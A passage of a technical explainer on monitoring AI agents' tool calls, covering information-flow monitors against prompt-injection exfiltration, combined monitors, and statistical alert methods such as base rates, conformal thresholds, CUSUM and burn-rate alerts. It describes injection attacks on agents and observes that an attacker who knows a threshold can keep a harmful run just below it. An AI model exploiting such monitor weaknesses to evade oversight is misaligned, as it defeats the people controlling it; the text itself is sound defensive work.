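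The study assumes that people approve legitimate requests and reject attacks. But someone who sees dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, so the labels may also improve safety by reducing the number of requests.

When a monitor blocks a call, it can reduce the loss further by offering the agent a way to continue. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that lists permitted remedies, such as approval for that one call. The monitor can also start a temporary copy of the agent to read untrusted material. The copy returns only a value in a preset form, such as a number or an item from a list, and the original agent's label stays the same. For the invoice tool, the copy could read the invoice and return the currency and date. The copy might still return the wrong currency, because the check covers only the form of the answer.

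The monitor has to consider what a call will read as well as what the agent has already read. In one test scenario, a single tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. The agent has read nothing private before the call, so a monitor that checked only its current label would allow the email. Before the monitor decides, Kravchenko and colleagues add the label of the data the tool is expected to read, and the monitor then blocks the call.

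They tested the system with three models on 20 simulated office tasks. Agents completed 88% to 90% of their runs, and no attack succeeded in 600 attempts. Without the restrictions, agents completed 90% to 92.5% of runs, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without the temporary copies and to 35% without the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in those runs either, so most of the lost work came from blocking calls without offering an alternative.

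The results were weaker on AgentThreatBench, a benchmark by other developers. Agents completed 64% to 77% of its tasks, and again no attack succeeded. The 600 office runs repeat the same 20 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 600 different tasks would. The protection also depends on accurately describing what each tool reads and sends.

### Several monitors on one stream of events

Labels for private data wouldn't reveal the euro error or the exhausted quota, so a company needs several monitors. Ferrando tested two on the same stream of events, from an agent that repairs computer systems and sends reports. The order monitor allows a repair only if it was approved within the last six steps and a checkpoint was saved within the last three. It also blocks reports marked as secret. The report monitor checks each report's destination against a list and searches its text for a particular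 secret string. Either monitor can block a call.

The test consisted of seven fixed paths with 34 tool decisions, of which six were unsafe.

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests allowed, of 6 | Safe requests blocked, of 28 | Faults missed |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | All |
| Order monitor | 2 | 0 | A report to an unlisted destination, and a secret report marked as public |
| Report monitor | 2 | 0 | A repair without approval, and one with an outdated approval |
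| Both | 0 | 0 | None |

A script chose the actions instead of a language model. Ferrando designed the paths around the two monitors' rules, so we can't use the perfect joint result to estimate how many faults they would catch in real work. The result confirms that monitors with different inputs can control the same agent. In four more runs, a small language model chose the actions and the order monitor blocked the unsafe ones, but each scenario ran only once.

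Extra monitors added little delay. A guarded tool call took 0.57 milliseconds with one monitor and 1.17 milliseconds with eight. These monitors returned a result immediately without analysing anything, so the figures exclude the time real checks would take.

Ferrando also tested what happens when events lose their task identifier. The agent received approval inside its own software and sent its reports through the Model Context Protocol. Two of the eight report requests were legitimate. With events from both sources and an identifier for each incident, the monitors made the right decision every time. Without the identifier, they let one unsafe report through because an approval for one incident seemed to cover another. When the order monitor received only the protocol's events, it had no record of any approval and blocked both legitimate reports.

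## How an alert threshold trades false alarms against missed failures

Ferrando's two monitors checked for broken rules, so they needed no numeric threshold. A signal such as token use has no clear boundary between normal and faulty runs. Wherever the company sets the threshold, some normal runs will probably exceed it and some failed runs will probably stay below it.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose that the invoice tool uses a median of 4,000 tokens in normal runs and 12,000 in runs where it gets stuck rereading a page, and that token counts in both groups follow the lognormal distribution described earlier, with σ = 0.5.

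| Threshold (tokens) | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6,000 | 20.9% | 91.7% |
| 8,000 | 8.3% | 79.1% |
| 12,000 | 1.4% | 50.0% |
| 16,000 | 0.28% | 28.3% |
| 24,000 | 0.02% | 8.3% |

Raising the threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. No setting combines high detection with few false alarms, because the token counts of failures and normal runs overlap. A better signal reduces the overlap. For example, if σ fell to 0.25 in both groups when only invoices of equal length were compared, the 8,000-token threshold would catch 95% of the failures with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

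A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It starts where both rates are zero, because a very high threshold never raises an alert, and ends where both are 100%. A monitor that flagged runs at random would produce a straight diagonal line between these two points. For a useful signal, the curve reaches a high detection rate while the false-alarm rate is still low.

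Some monitors for agents do only a little better than chance. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applied general rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo and flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. On the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of the attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs, because ordinary banking also involves moving money. The records contained no approvals, so the rules could use only the type of action, and a list of keywords would have given the same results. The paper concludes that no single generic threshold suits all work, and that rules this broad are better for choosing runs for human review than for blocking calls.

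### When failures are rare

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are faulty. A monitor with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% catches 9 or 10 of the faulty calls. It also raises about 1,000 false alerts (1% of the 99,990 normal calls), so fewer than one alert in 100 points to a faulty call.

In general, if a share *π* of calls is faulty, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, then

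precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 90% |

Suppose 10 of every 100,000 calls are faulty, and a monitor catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the sound calls. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real, is then 0.94%. Catching all 10 faulty calls would raise precision only to 0.99%, while halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double it. For about half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

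Axelsson made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base rate is the share of cases that are real failures, and the fallacy is to ignore it when interpreting an alarm. Axelsson assumed a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms would be real if the software caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70%. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

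Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests and found that the false-alarm rates of systems that look for unusual behaviour were at least ten times too high. Some systems that look for known attacks came close to the target, though it was unclear how well they would do outside the tests. Recent detectors for agents can be much further from the target. If 1 run in 10,000 were an attack, AgentDojo's overall detection rate of 70.1% and false-alarm rate of 29.3% would mean that only about 1 alert in 4,200 was real. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that an earlier detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic records, had a false-alarm rate of 66.7%.

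The choice of threshold also depends on how many false alarms the people receiving the alerts will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments that measured this for security staff. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system long before half its alarms were false.

The base rate also depends on what the monitor counts as one case. If the 100,000 calls belong to 10,000 tasks and the 10 faulty calls to 10 different tasks, 1 task in 1,000 is faulty, compared with 1 call in 10,000. A 1% false-alarm rate per task then means about 100 false alerts a day. This figure holds only if the monitor computes one signal for the whole task. If it raises an alert whenever any of a task's ten calls crosses a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate per call, up to about 10% of normal tasks could cause an alert.

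### Weighing the two kinds of error

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that investigating every alarm is expensive, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. A company can choose a policy between these extremes by assigning a cost to each false alarm and each missed intrusion.

Let *p* be the probability that a run has failed, given its signal. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed failure. An alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, because the money is wasted only if the run was normal. Staying silent has an expected cost of *pM*. The alert is the cheaper choice, or equally cheap, when (1 − *p*)*F* ≤ *pM*, which rearranges to

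*p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Ling and Sheng (2008) set out this derivation in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* and credit the theory mainly to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If checking a false alarm costs €20 and a missed failure costs €10,000, the cut-off is 20 / 10,020, or about 0.2%, so an alert is worth raising even if only about one in 500 similar alerts is real.

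The next table applies these invented costs to the token thresholds, for 100,000 runs that include 10 failures.

| Threshold (tokens) | False alerts | Missed failures (average) | Total cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8,000 | 8,290 | 2.1 | €187,000 |
| 12,000 | 1,400 | 5.0 | €78,000 |
| 13,700 | 690 | 6.0 | €74,000 |
| 16,000 | 280 | 7.2 | €77,000 |
| 24,000 | 17 | 9.2 | €92,000 |
| No monitor | 0 | 10.0 | €100,000 |

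Cost is lowest with a threshold of about 13,700 tokens, where a run has a 0.2% probability of being a failure. A threshold of twice typical use, or 8,000 tokens, costs nearly twice as much as having no monitor. Even the best threshold saves only about a quarter of the losses, so the company would probably gain more from finding a better signal than from adjusting the threshold further.

The rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. But if an alert comes after the ledger tool has written a wrong entry, the company still has to pay to correct it. *M* should then be the amount the alert saves, not the total damage. If the correction costs €4,000 of the €10,000, the alert saves €6,000 and the cut-off rises to 0.33%. Under this rule, an alert that comes too late to save any money is never worth raising.

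It also assumes that every case has the same costs, which is often false. In Elkan's example, a bank approves or refuses credit card payments. Refusing an honest customer costs about the same whatever the size of the payment, but approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount. If a missed error in the invoice tool costs the amount of the invoice, the cut-off is 29% for an invoice of €50 and 0.04% for one of €50,000, so a single token threshold can't suit both.

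The costs must also be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found a violation of this rule in a widely available data set on bank loans. Its cost table lists a cost of 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted, although the bank has the same money after either refusal. The 1 is a lost profit, measured from a different baseline than the 5 listed for a default.

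Finally, *p* has to be an accurate probability, and a trained detector's output may not be one. Suppose a detector learned from records in which half the runs had failed, and it gives a new run a 90% probability of failure, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 run in 10,000 fails in real work, Elkan's correction for a changed base rate divides those odds by 9,999, which leaves a probability of 0.09%. This is below the 0.2% cut-off, so the company shouldn't raise an alert. The correction assumes that failed runs look the same in both settings and that normal runs do too.

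The cost of a missed failure is usually the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Failures are rare, so a company has few past cases, and it knows only about the ones somebody found. The damage may appear months later, when a supplier disputes a payment. It may also depend on what other tools did with the wrong result. A few very expensive cases can dominate the average. If the company knows only that *M* lies between €1,000 and €100,000, the cut-off could be anywhere from 2% to 0.02%.

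The cost of a false alarm also depends on how many alerts there are. The €20 may cover an accountant's time for each one at ten alerts a day, but at 700 a day the accountant may start closing alerts unread and miss failures that the monitor correctly flagged. The company can reduce this problem by choosing the cheapest threshold that keeps alerts within the number its staff can properly check.

### Calibrating from normal runs

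Ling and Sheng describe a method that doesn't require estimating probabilities. It tries different cut-offs on past cases with known outcomes and keeps the one whose errors do the least total harm. This requires a reasonable number of known failures, but most tools have few or none. Normal runs are much easier to collect and are enough to control the false-alarm rate.

Suppose the company has the token counts of *n* normal runs and raises an alert when a new run exceeds the largest of them. If the new run is also normal, it is one of *n* + 1 similar runs, each equally likely to have the highest count, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 / (*n* + 1), or less if ties are possible. With 999 past runs, the expected false-alarm rate is at most 0.1%. To reach 0.01%, the rate at which about half the alerts were real in the earlier example, the company needs 9,999 normal runs, which takes ten months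 at 1,000 runs a month.

A lower threshold works in the same way. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a general version in which each new run gets the value

(1 + number of past runs with a signal at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

The monitor raises an alert when this value is no greater than the false-alarm rate the company accepts. The method works for any signal, whatever the shape of its distribution. If the company trains a model to produce the signal, it has to calibrate on runs it didn't use for training. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) points out that the guarantee covers only false alarms. A signal unrelated to failure can have the intended false-alarm rate and still miss almost all failures.

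The guarantee is also an average over many possible baselines, while a company usually has only one. Bates and colleagues show that if the threshold is the *k*th-highest of *n* baseline values, the real false-alarm rate for a fixed baseline follows a Beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*. If the threshold is the largest of 999 values, the average rate is 0.1%, but there is a 14% chance that the real rate is above 0.2% and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%.

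The false-alarm rate becomes more predictable as *k*, the number of past normal runs at or above the threshold, increases. Its typical relative error is about 1/√*k*. Reducing that error to 10% takes 100 such runs, which means collecting about 10,000 normal runs if the false-alarm rate is 1%. Developers often use far fewer. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that sets its threshold from 200 clean examples, with a target rate of 10%. Only about 20 of those examples would be at or above the threshold, so by the same formula the real rate could easily be between 6% and 14%.

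### When past runs are a poor guide

The 1 / (*n* + 1) result requires past and future normal runs to be exchangeable. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering its members leaves their joint probability unchanged. Roughly, if somebody shuffled the past and future runs together, their signals would not help anyone recover the original order.

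A new version of the tool can break this condition. So can a slow memory leak, because later runs use more memory than earlier ones, and the month-end rush, because its busy days cluster together and a mid-month baseline includes none of them. An attacker who knows the threshold can also keep a harmful run just below it, which lowers the detection rate without changing the false-alarm rate.

A company can correct for a change in the mix of work by weighting past runs differently. Suppose long invoices make up 10% of the baseline but 40% of current work. Each long invoice in the baseline then gets a weight of 4, and each short one gets a weight of 2/3. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that this works only if normal use for each kind of invoice has stayed the same and the baseline contains enough examples of every kind. Weighting can't help if the company starts receiving handwritten invoices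 and the baseline has none.

The baseline may also contain unnoticed failures, which tend to have high values and so raise the threshold. If the company uses the largest past value, a single stuck run can set the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured the effect on six image datasets, using baselines that were 5% abnormal and a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

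| Treatment of the baseline | False-alarm rate | Detections, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---:|---:|
| No cleaning | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Delete the top 5% without checking | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Check the top 50 and delete only abnormal ones | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Remove every abnormal example (impossible in practice) | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Hidden failures therefore made the monitor raise fewer alerts and miss more failures. Deleting the highest values without checking them produced more detections, but only because it also removed normal examples and let false alarms rise to more than three times the target. With a baseline of 50 individually checked examples, the monitor detected nothing. The lowest false-alarm rate that 50 values can support is 1/51, or about 2%, so the method could never raise an alert at a 1% target.

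For the invoice tool, the accountants could check the 50 past runs with the highest token use and remove only the confirmed failures. This works only if failures use many tokens. If a fault makes the tool skip pages and use fewer tokens, the accountants should also check the runs with the lowest token use. Cleaning the baseline can't help with a tool that has been wrong since its first run, as many of the tools in EvolveTool-Bench were, because its baseline consists mostly of failures.

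### Fixed limits, standard deviations, quantiles and learned bands

| Method | Example for the invoice tool | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 8,000 tokens | Somebody's judgement | Unknown false-alarm rate at first |
| Standard deviations | Mean plus three standard deviations | Data close to a bell curve | Skewed data and extreme values |
| Quantile | 99th percentile of normal runs | Many representative runs | Measures rarity, not harm |
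| Learned band | A normal range that software keeps updating | A long history | Can adapt to a slow fault |

A fixed threshold is the best choice when it corresponds to a real limit, such as the amount of memory a machine has. Otherwise, it can be badly wrong. For example, Ba showed that the error rates of fixed cut-offs for the population stability index depend on sample size.

Three standard deviations above the mean is a popular threshold because only 0.135% of values on a bell curve exceed it. Token use is usually skewed, which makes that percentage wrong. For the invoice tool, with a median of 4,000 tokens and σ = 0.5, the threshold is about 11,800 tokens, and 1.5% of normal runs exceed it. In 100,000 normal runs, this produces about 1,540 false alerts instead of the 135 expected from a bell curve.

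The rule also fails for runs that use too few tokens. The mean minus three standard deviations is below zero here, so the monitor could never flag such a run, even if the tool had read only the first line of an invoice. If the data are lognormal, calculating the limits from the logarithms of the token counts solves both problems. The normal range then runs from about 890 to 17,900 tokens, with 0.135% of normal runs below it and 0.135% above.

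An undetected failure among past runs can raise the alert threshold even on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, and 99 past runs average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 400. The threshold would be 5,200 tokens. Adding one stuck run that used 400,000 tokens raises it to about 126,000, because the extreme value increases both the mean and the standard deviation. On a logarithmic scale, the same run still raises the threshold to about 17,000. A 95th percentile, which RATION uses for its budgets, would hardly change.

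In *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on an agent's normal behavior, including how often it chooses each tool, how many steps it takes and how often it hands work to a person. It then recommends alert bands learned from this data, on the grounds that fixed thresholds catch obvious faults but miss gradual change. Google's engineers, by contrast, avoid automatically learned thresholds. AWS sells a service that computes such bands, and its guidance gives no false-alarm or detection rates for them.

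Whether two to four weeks is enough depends on how many values the company collects in that time. The invoice tool makes roughly 500 to 1,000 runs in that period, enough for an expected false-alarm rate of 0.1% to 0.2% per run. A daily figure, such as the share of invoices the tool passes to an accountant, provides only 14 to 28 values. With the threshold set at the largest of these, the lowest false-alarm rate they can support is 3% to 7% per day, or one or two false alerts a month.

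AWS also advises updating the baseline weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. A baseline that never changes will eventually make every day look abnormal. But a band that follows recent data will adapt to slow growth, like the rolling baselines described earlier, so the company monitoring the agents also needs a fixed reference for comparison.

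## Repeated checks over time and across many tools

A false-alarm rate that suits one tool can produce too many false alerts across a whole company. If a company runs 1,000 tools and checks four signals on each of them every hour, it makes 1,000 × 4 × 24 = 96,000 checks a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would then produce 96 false alerts a day when nothing is wrong. To get only one a day, the company would need a rate of about 0.001%. Reaching that rate by setting each threshold at the highest of its past normal values, as described earlier, would require about 96,000 of those values for every signal, or 11 years of hourly checks.

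Correlation between the signals does not change the average of 96 false alerts a day, but it affects when they arrive. If hundreds of tools rely on one service that is sometimes slow, the false alerts might come in bursts of 480 about once every five days, with none in between.

### Limiting the share of false alerts

A company can limit the false discovery rate instead of the rate of false alarms per check. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alerts that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no alerts. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Ba includes for monitoring many features at once. It uses each signal's *p*-value, which is the probability that normal behaviour would produce a value at least as extreme as the one observed.

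1. Sort the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *i*th one with the limit *iq* / *m*, where *q* is the false discovery rate the company accepts.
3. Find the largest *i* whose *p*-value is within its limit. Raise an alert for that signal and for every signal with a smaller *p*-value.

Here is an invented example with ten signals and *q* = 10%.

| Rank | *p*-value | Limit | Alert |
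|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.070 | 0.04 | No |
| 5–10 | Above 0.2 | 0.05–0.10 | No |

The signal at rank 2 is just over its own limit but still causes an alert, because the signal at rank 3 is within its limit. Under a simpler correction that divides the 10% equally among the ten signals, only the signal at rank 1 would cause an alert.

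The procedure works less well when failures are rare. Suppose the company applies it every hour to all 4,000 signals. When no tool is faulty, every alert is false, so a *q* of 10% still allows false alerts in one hour out of ten, or about 2.4 hours a day. If there is one real failure a day, most alerts could be false even though every hour meets the 10% guarantee.

A short baseline can also prevent alerts. With 4,000 signals, the limit at rank 1 is 0.000025, but a *p*-value based on 999 past runs can't be lower than 0.001. At least 40 signals would have to exceed all their past values in the same hour before the procedure could raise any alert.

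The standard guarantee covers independent signals and some kinds of positive correlation. Tokens and running time usually rise together, which may meet this condition, but two tools that compete for one machine can be negatively correlated. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli holds for any correlation. It divides *q* by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, which is about 8.9 for 4,000 signals. A *q* of 10% therefore becomes 1.1%, and the monitor misses more failures. The guarantee is still an average, so with strongly correlated signals it allows many quiet hours and an occasional hour in which hundreds of alerts are all false.

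Real faults also set off several alerts at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into three test applications, each made of 11 to 41 connected services, and monitored them with 44 alert rules. Each fault began in one service and could spread to others that depended on it. Depending on the application, 39% to 76% of the alerts were compatible with more than one active fault, partly because the test kept about six faults active at a time. But even a single fault can set off many alerts. If the currency converter stops working, every tool that calls it can raise one. Grouping alerts by the service the tools share would show the engineer one problem instead of fifty.

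Somebody also has to maintain 4,000 thresholds. Google strongly advises against separate alert settings for each part of a large system. It sorts requests into a few classes, five in its example, and uses the same settings for every request in a class. A company could similarly group its tools by whether they write to the accounts or only read them.

### Adding up small departures with CUSUM

A monitor that judges each value by itself ignores the evidence in a small change that lasts. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", collects that evidence. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for factory inspection. The monitor first expresses each value as a number of standard deviations from the baseline average, *y* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*, and then computes

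*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *y*ᵢ − *k*),

starting from *S*₀ = 0. The allowance *k* absorbs ordinary variation. If the sum would fall below zero, the monitor resets it to zero, so a long quiet period can't hide a later rise. The monitor raises an alert when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. A second sum, with the sign of *y* reversed, detects falls.

Suppose the invoice tool's daily median is normally 4,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 400. From day 4, a fault makes the tool use roughly 500 tokens more. The table uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

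| Day | Tokens | *y* | Calculation | *S* |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 3,800 | −0.5 | 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1.0, reset | 0 |
| 2 | 4,320 | 0.8 | 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3,880 | −0.3 | 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.5, reset | 0 |
| 4 | 4,520 | 1.3 | 0 + 1.3 − 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4,680 | 1.7 | 0.8 + 1.7 − 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 4,240 | 0.6 | 2.0 + 0.6 − 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 4,760 | 1.9 | 2.1 + 1.9 − 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 4,480 | 1.2 | 3.5 + 1.2 − 0.5 | 4.2 |
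| 9 | 4,600 | 1.5 | 4.2 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 5.2 (alert) |
| 10 | 4,440 | 1.1 | 5.2 + 1.1 − 0.5 | 5.8 |

CUSUM raises an alert on day 9. A limit three standard deviations above the average, at 5,200 tokens, would not have raised one in the ten days. The sum was last at zero on day 3, so the change probably began on day 4. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, estimates the new average as *μ* + *σk* + *σS* / *N*, where *N* is the number of values since the last zero. Here that is 4,000 + 200 + 400 × 5.2 / 6, or about 4,550 tokens.

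The standard measure of such a monitor is its average run length, the average number of checks before it raises an alert. It should be long while the tool is working normally and short after a fault begins. The chapter compares a single-point limit of three standard deviations with the CUSUM settings used above. In the last column, the sum starts at *h*/2 instead of zero.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Single-point limit | CUSUM | CUSUM with a head start |
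|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (normal) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

To detect a shift of one standard deviation, CUSUM needs about a quarter as many checks as the single-point limit and gives fewer false alarms. The single-point limit is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, and the chapter notes that factories often run both for this reason. The head start is useful just after a repair, when the fault may still be there.

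These settings suit a single signal, but with 4,000 signals and 96,000 checks a day, one false alarm per 465 checks means about 206 false alerts a day. To reduce that to one a day, the company has to raise both limits, which adds much less delay with CUSUM. By a standard approximation, *h* rises from 5 to about 10.3, and the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation rises from 10 checks to 21. The single-point limit has to rise to about 4.4 standard deviations, which increases its average delay for the same shift to roughly 3,000 checks. With hourly checks, that is 21 hours with CUSUM and about four months with the single-point limit.

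The figures assume that the values are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the baseline is accurately known. An error in the baseline average matters more with CUSUM because the monitor adds it again at every check. If the average is wrong by a quarter of a standard deviation, false alarms occur roughly every 140 checks instead of every 465. An error of that size is common when the baseline comes from two to four weeks of daily values, the period AWS recommends.

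CUSUM also requires choosing the size of shift to detect. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends an allowance of half that size, which gives the shortest detection delay for that shift among all charts with the same average time between false alarms. A larger allowance detects large shifts faster and small ones more slowly. CUSUM suits a lasting jump, while the slope tests described earlier suit steady growth.

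A weighted moving average is a common alternative to CUSUM. Each new average *z* combines the latest value with the previous average, for example *z*ᵢ = 0.2*x*ᵢ + 0.8*z*ᵢ₋₁, so older values gradually lose influence. With its limit set for the same 465 checks between false alarms, it detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 checks, as CUSUM does, and detects larger shifts slightly sooner than CUSUM.

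### Tests that allow any number of looks

Suppose the company accepts a 2% error rate from the invoice tool, and the accountants check a random sample of its entries. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate is valid if they look at the results once, at a time they chose in advance. If they repeat the test as results accumulate, each look adds another chance of a false alarm. With evenly spaced looks, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten looks and 37% after 100. CUSUM doesn't solve this, because its finite average run length means a false alarm will eventually occur.

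A test martingale keeps the total risk limited however often anyone looks. It is easiest to understand as a series of fair bets against the claim that the error rate is 2%. The bettor starts with €1 and bets as if the error rate were 6%:

- After a correct entry, the money is multiplied by 0.94 / 0.98, or about 0.959.
- After a wrong entry, it is multiplied by 0.06 / 0.02 = 3.

If the true error rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.98 × 0.959 + 0.02 × 3 = 1, so the bettor has no expected gain. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the money ever reaches 1/*α* is then at most *α*. For a lifetime false-alarm risk of 5%, the monitor therefore raises an alert at €20. After 50 entries with five errors, the bettor has 3⁵ × 0.959⁴⁵, or about €37, which triggers an alert. With four errors, the bettor would have about €12, and the accountants could continue checking.

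The same idea produces a confidence sequence, a range for the true error rate that the monitor updates after every entry. A 95% sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate across all updates at once. An ordinary 95% confidence interval provides that guarantee for only one check.

This guarantee delays the alert if the tool works well for a long time before it fails. At a true error rate of 2%, the bettor slowly loses money and typically has less than a millionth of a cent left after 1,000 entries. If the error rate then rises to 6%, an alert takes about 820 more entries, compared with about 110 if the rate had been 6% from the start.

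CUSUM avoids this loss. A monitor becomes a CUSUM for error rates if it adds the logarithms of the multipliers instead of multiplying them, and resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative. The reset keeps the monitor sensitive to late faults, but the lifetime guarantee no longer holds. A test martingale is therefore a good choice for deciding whether to accept a new version of a tool, and CUSUM for monitoring a tool that may run for years. The use of logarithms also explains why the recommended allowance is half the shift. For values on a bell curve and a shift of *δ*, the logarithm of the multiplier is *δ*(*y* − *δ*/2), which subtracts half the shift from each value.

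The company can divide the risk of a false alert equally among its tools. For 1,000 tools and a total risk of 5%, each alert limit rises from €20 to €20,000. The chance that any tool ever causes a false alert is then at most 5%, whatever the correlation between tools. However, a fault present from the start takes about 370 entries to detect instead of 110. The guarantee also requires that, within each tool, the chance of an error stays at or below 2% whatever happened before. It fails if the accountants check a batch from one difficult supplier where errors cluster.

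### Burn-rate alerts

CUSUM and test martingales are used to detect a change, whereas a burn-rate alert is based on how soon an allowance will run out. In Google's version, the allowance is a budget of failures set by a reliability target. If a service promises that 99.9% of requests will succeed over 30 days, its budget is the 0.1% that may fail. The burn rate is how fast failures use up the budget, relative to the rate that would use exactly all of it in 30 days. At a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three.

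To raise an alert when a share *f* of the budget goes within a window of *w* hours, the threshold must be

*f* × 720 / *w*,

because 30 days have 720 hours. Google's recommended multiples follow directly:

| Budget used | Long window | Calculation | Burn rate | Short window | Response |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 0.02 × 720 / 1 | 14.4 | 5 minutes | Call an engineer |
| 5% | 6 hours | 0.05 × 720 / 6 | 6 | 30 minutes | Call an engineer |
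| 10% | 3 days | 0.10 × 720 / 72 | 1 | 6 hours | Open a ticket for a working day |

A single alert rule can miss serious faults. If the only rule required a burn rate of 36 over one hour, a service with a steady burn rate of 35 would use its whole budget in 20.5 hours without triggering an alert. Using several rules allows the monitor to catch severe faults quickly and still detect slower ones. The time from the start of a fault to the alert is the window multiplied by the threshold and divided by the actual burn rate. In a total outage, with a burn rate of 1,000, the one-hour rule raises an alert after about 52 seconds. At a burn rate of 10, that rule never triggers, but the six-hour rule raises an alert after 3.6 hours. A severe fault can trigger all the rules at once, so the monitor needs to suppress duplicate alerts.

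The long window shows that the loss is large enough to matter, and the short one shows that it is still happening. Without the short window, the one-hour alert could continue for almost an hour after someone had fixed the fault, instead of stopping within about five minutes. With only the five-minute window, a burst that used less than 0.2% of the monthly budget would be enough to call an engineer. Google suggests making the short window one-twelfth of the long one.

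The percentages are a judgement about what deserves attention, and Google calls them reasonable starting numbers. Other companies have adopted them. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*, the documentation for a commercial monitoring product, uses the same thresholds and the same one-twelfth ratio. SoundCloud's *Alerting on SLOs like Pros* warns that "you are not Google" and that blind copying could go badly wrong. This warning is especially relevant to companies with AI tools, because token use doesn't behave like an error rate.

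An error budget counts only failures, so a healthy service normally uses it slowly. A token budget counts useful work too. If the company set the invoice tool's budget at its normal use, the burn rate would be about 1 in an ordinary month, and the three-day rule would raise alerts about half the time. Suppose instead that the tool normally uses 4 million tokens a month and has a budget of 8 million, which makes its normal burn rate 0.5. The one-hour rule then raises an alert at 160,000 tokens, or 40 ordinary runs. If a faulty schedule starts the tool 500 times an hour, as in the earlier example, the alert comes after about five minutes. At that rate, the whole budget would run out in four hours.

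The month-end rush could still cause a false alert. If a third of the month's invoices arrive in the last three days, the tool uses 1.33 million tokens in that time and its burn rate is about 1.7. The company could compare those days with the end of the previous month or give them a larger share of the budget.

The maximum burn rate also differs. Errors can't exceed 100% of requests, so a service with a 99.9% target has a maximum burn rate of 1,000. With a 90% target, the maximum is 10, so the burn rate can never reach the one-hour rule's threshold of 14.4. Token use has no natural maximum, so a company needs a hard limit as well as an alert.

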